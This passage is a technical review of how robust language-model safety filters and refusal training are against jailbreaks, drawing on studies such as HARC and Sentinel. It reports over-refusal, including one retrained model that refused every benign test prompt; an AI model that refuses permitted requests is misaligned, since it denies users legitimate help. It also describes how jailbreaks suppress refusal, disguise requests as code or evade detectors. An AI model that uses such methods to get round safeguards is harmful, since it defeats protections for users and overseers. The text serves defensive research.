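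Let $M$ be 2 and $L$ be 4, so the input is safe against changes smaller than 0.5. If training doubles every activation, the classes are twice as far apart and $M$ rises to 4, but $L$ also doubles to 8, so the safe radius is still 0.5. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) argues that a large margin is not evidence of robustness unless $L$ is known and small.

Many metric losses scale vectors to length 1, which rules out simple doubling, but training can still magnify the differences in angle that separate the classes. Fixed length also limits $M$, because no point on a sphere of radius 1 is more than 1 away from a flat boundary through the centre. Once the two classes sit at opposite points, only a smaller $L$ can increase the safe radius.

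Circle loss, the triplet loss and ArcFace all reward a larger $M$ but do not penalize $L$. Pairing two wordings of the same request reduces sensitivity only to the kinds of rewording in the pairs. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) proposes a more direct method for classifiers that divides the differences between class scores by their Lipschitz constants and trains on the result.

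Detectors that compare a request with stored examples need a wider gap. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the nearest stored example is closer than every other by more than $\delta$, it stays the nearest for all input changes up to $\delta/(2L)$. The bound is divided by 2 because one change can move the activation away from the nearest example and towards another at the same time. In the earlier example, the lookalike was 0.14 farther from the anchor than the harmful positive, so with an $L$ of 4 the guarantee covers changes only up to about 0.0175.

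These formulas give a guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary. The real distance may be larger, so a small $M/L$ doesn't prove that an attack exists. For language models, this guarantee is mostly unavailable. Brau and colleagues explain that the standard attention step has no finite $L$ over all possible inputs. They know of no transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with guarantees comparable to those for older image networks. A guarantee also covers only the stability of a decision, so a model that confidently mistakes a harmful request for a benign one would keep making that mistake for all nearby inputs.

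### What is a small change to a text?

Unlike an image, a prompt can't change by an arbitrarily small amount, because any edit changes at least one token. The formula applies to the vectors that represent these tokens in the model's input. If the safe radius is smaller than the distance between the two closest token vectors, the only prompt of the same length inside the radius is the original one. The guarantee then helps only against attackers who can alter the vectors directly, as in the embedding attacks on the triplet defence.

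Changes can instead be measured by counting edited words, but seemingly harmful requests then strictly limit the safe radius. "How do I kill a Python process?" becomes "How do I kill a person?" with two edits, replacing one word and deleting another. If both activations are at least $M$ from a flat boundary, on opposite sides, they are at least $2M$ apart. Two edits cover that distance, so $L$ is at least $M$, and the safe radius $M/L$ is at most one word. The guarantee covers only changes smaller than the radius, so it doesn't cover even a single edit.

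In general, no loss can guarantee correct classification under edits larger than half the distance between the closest harmful and benign requests. Separating lookalikes requires a model whose activations change sharply in response to small edits, and attackers can search for small edits that cause misclassification. Face recognition doesn't have this conflict, because slightly changing every pixel doesn't turn one person into another.

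Counting the changed words also understates what attackers can do, because they can change every word of a request and keep its purpose. A useful guarantee would cover all wordings with the same purpose. That would require measuring distance by meaning, and researchers have no agreed way to do so.

### What happened in image retrieval

At first, researchers used metric learning as a defence. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) added a triplet loss to an image classifier's training. Each triplet included at least one adversarial image, which someone had altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it.

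Panum and colleagues then tested metric-learned models. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class, before and after small alterations. In adversarial training, the model also learns from altered images.

| Training | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise contrastive loss | 59.1 → 3.9 | 74.0 → 1.4 | 71.8 → 0.7 |
| Triplet loss | 59.3 → 4.0 | 74.0 → 0.7 | 69.6 → 0.2 |
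| Pairwise loss, adversarial training | 58.2 → 20.3 | 72.1 → 35.7 | 66.7 → 53.6 |
| Triplet loss, adversarial training | 53.4 → 16.9 | 71.9 → 36.2 | 64.0 → 39.3 |

Both losses separated the classes well enough for ordinary use, but neither gave any real protection against attack. Adversarial training recovered part of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 1 to 6 points.

The same study retested VisualPhishNet, a system that detects phishing sites by comparing screenshots, and found it less robust than its developers had reported. Its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 42.8%. Panum and colleagues' attack was brief, so a longer one might also lower the figures for their adversarially trained models.

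Newer models have the same weakness. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that the retrieval performance of CLIP, a widely used model for images and text, dropped almost to zero under attack. Adversarially trained versions performed much better under attack but slightly worse on unaltered images.

In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) attacked two current models that recognise places from photographs. After they changed each colour value by at most one step out of 255, the models' first result was right for no more than 0.2% of images. According to their review, earlier defences for retrieval had lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about 15 to 26 points on two standard collections, and some training runs had collapsed.

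Their own method combines three loss terms. The first is the model's original metric loss on unaltered images. The second requires an altered image to lie closer to the farthest photograph of the same place than to photographs of other places. The third keeps the altered image's vector near the original model's vector for the unaltered image, much as the triplet defence keeps benign activations near their original values.

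This raised accuracy under attack from zero to 47.3% in one model and 55.3% in the other, while lowering ordinary accuracy on validation data by at most five points. Adversarial training without the third term produced no usable model within that limit. But the new method lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 24 points on test images that differed strongly from the training data. If the same happened with requests, a robust filter would make most of its extra mistakes on unfamiliar requests, including benign ones.

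A request filter that compares prompts with fixed prototypes has one advantage over some of these systems. Ke (2025) points out in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* that an attacker can alter only one side of each comparison when inputs are compared with fixed references, but both sides when unlabelled inputs are grouped. The filter would lose this advantage if its developer kept adding users' prompts to the stored examples.

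### Linking recognition to refusal

Because a language model represents harmfulness and refusal in largely separate directions, a jailbreak can prevent a refusal even when the model represents the request as harmful. *HARC* describes a training method meant to prevent this. The study first examined three kinds of jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B. One left the harmfulness signal high and the refusal signal low, one did the opposite, and one lowered both. Once the model began writing a harmful answer, the harmfulness signal at least partly returned.

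The training therefore covers both the prompt and the first 32 tokens of the reply. Let $p_h$ and $p_r$ be the cosine similarities of the activations to the harmfulness and refusal directions. For harmful and benign text, the losses are

$$L_{\text{harmful}}=\max(0,\,0.5-p_h)+\max(0,\,0.5-p_r),$$
$$L_{\text{benign}}=\max(0,\,p_h)+\max(0,\,p_r).$$

A jailbreak with a harmfulness signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1 has a loss of 0.4, all of it from the low refusal signal. Two further loss terms train the model to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its word probabilities on benign text close to the original model's.

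No term in this loss links the two signals. Training raises both on harmful text and lowers both on benign text. The two directions still became more similar in the trained layers, which should make it harder to suppress refusal alone. This similarity might also mean that an informed attacker has to suppress only one signal instead of two.

The study trained versions with and without the margin terms on the same data, which helps separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the examples. The table gives the average harmfulness of replies to three kinds of jailbreak, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the percentage of XSTest's benign prompts that the model refused.

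| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, harmfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, refusals | Qwen2.5-7B, harmfulness | Qwen2.5-7B, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9 | 0.631 | 9.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.180 | 23.9 | 0.312 | 33.9 |
| Refusals plus the benign-text term | 0.233 | 6.5 | 0.400 | 9.6 |
| Margin terms also added (HARC) | 0.120 | 3.5 | 0.173 | 2.6 |

The benign-text term removed most of the wrong refusals that ordinary fine-tuning had caused. Adding the margin terms then roughly halved the harmfulness scores and lowered wrong refusals further, though only by a few prompts in Llama. This is some of the best evidence that a margin loss can help on fixed data. However, this loss compares each request with fixed directions, as a probe does, rather than with other requests.

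Larger models did worse on benign requests. In Qwen2.5-72B, refusals rose from 0.4% to 3.5% on XSTest and from 2.7% to 14.8% on CoCoNot. In Llama-3.1-70B, they rose from 4.8% to 6.5% on XSTest and from 2.0% to 7.4% on CoCoNot. The paper describes these rates as close to the original models', which is hard to accept for Qwen2.5-72B on CoCoNot, where refusals rose more than fivefold.

The tests of HARC used prompts released with earlier attacks, and the paper states that it didn't evaluate attacks designed against this defence. Even so, one of the four attack types in the full tests, which writes requests as computer code, remained fairly successful. Its harmfulness score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen2.5-7B.

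The paper's explanation is that activations for these prompts are nearly perpendicular to both directions, which leaves the loss almost no gradient. But the gradient of a cosine with respect to an activation $h$ has length $\sin\theta/\|h\|$, where $\theta$ is the angle to the direction, so it is largest when the two are perpendicular. A likelier explanation is that the training data contained few or no requests written as code. If so, adding some might help, but the next unfamiliar disguise could cause the same problem.

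### Probes at several layers

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) adds a detector called Sentinel and leaves the model unchanged. Sentinel feeds the last token's activations from five to eight layers into one small classifier. The chosen layers respond differently to disguised prompts, so one layer can detect prompts that another misses.

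The abstract reports more than 94% accuracy under attack, where other detectors' accuracy drops by 32%. The 94% figure is consistent with the results on three fixed collections of harmful prompts for image generators. Two contain prompts altered to get past filters, and the third contains real-world prompts. Accuracy ranged from 88% to more than 99%, depending on the model and collection.

Sentinel did much worse against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, who evaded a single-layer version every time and the multi-layer version in up to 58% of cases. Using several layers helped, but the 94% detection rate does not hold against such an attacker. The 58% may overstate the danger, because it appears to count evasions of the detector, and a prompt that evades it might no longer produce a useful harmful answer.

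Liu and colleagues also report a "stricter" test in which the attacker had to satisfy an additional condition on the model's activations. The attack always failed, but a real attacker could ignore that condition, so the failure is little evidence of the detector's strength.

Sentinel's results on benign text are a bigger concern. Its training data contained 1,000 sexually explicit texts and 1,000 sentences about happy home life, but no seemingly harmful requests. On a mixed collection of tweets and other texts, its accuracy was about 84% in all six models tested. But about 84% of those texts were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have been equally accurate. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that Sentinel flagged between 91% and 100% of the benign texts, depending on the model. A detector with that many false alarms would be unusable on such text even if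 no attacker could evade it.

### Testing with an informed attacker

Testing a defence on a fixed collection of jailbreaks shows whether it stops existing attacks, but attackers can study a deployed defence's responses and adapt. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which defences work against known attacks but are weaker against stronger or better-tuned ones. Circuit breakers fit this pattern, since embedding attacks succeeded far more often in Simko and colleagues' tests than in the original tests.

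An informed test should give the attacker every advantage a real one might have and impose no extra restrictions. It should count harmful answers as well as evasions. A failed attack does not prove safety, because some defences disrupt only one search method and leave the vulnerable inputs in place. Kira and colleagues checked for this by repeating their tests with stronger search methods, and the protection held.

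As with encoded prompts, testing a defence against deliberate attack also requires running it at the same settings on benign requests, in this case ones that seem harmful. When the HARC study retrained Qwen2.5-7B with its own implementation of RepBend, the harmfulness score fell to 0.019, but the model refused every benign XSTest prompt.

Researchers also need to know whether a loss has changed $M$, $L$ or both. They could reuse the two models from the proposed fine-tuning test, one trained with Circle loss and one with cross-entropy, and have an informed attacker attack both. For each attacked request, they would record how far its activation moved as a fraction of its starting distance from the boundary. If Circle loss doubles that starting distance but the same input changes also move activations twice as far, it has added no protection.
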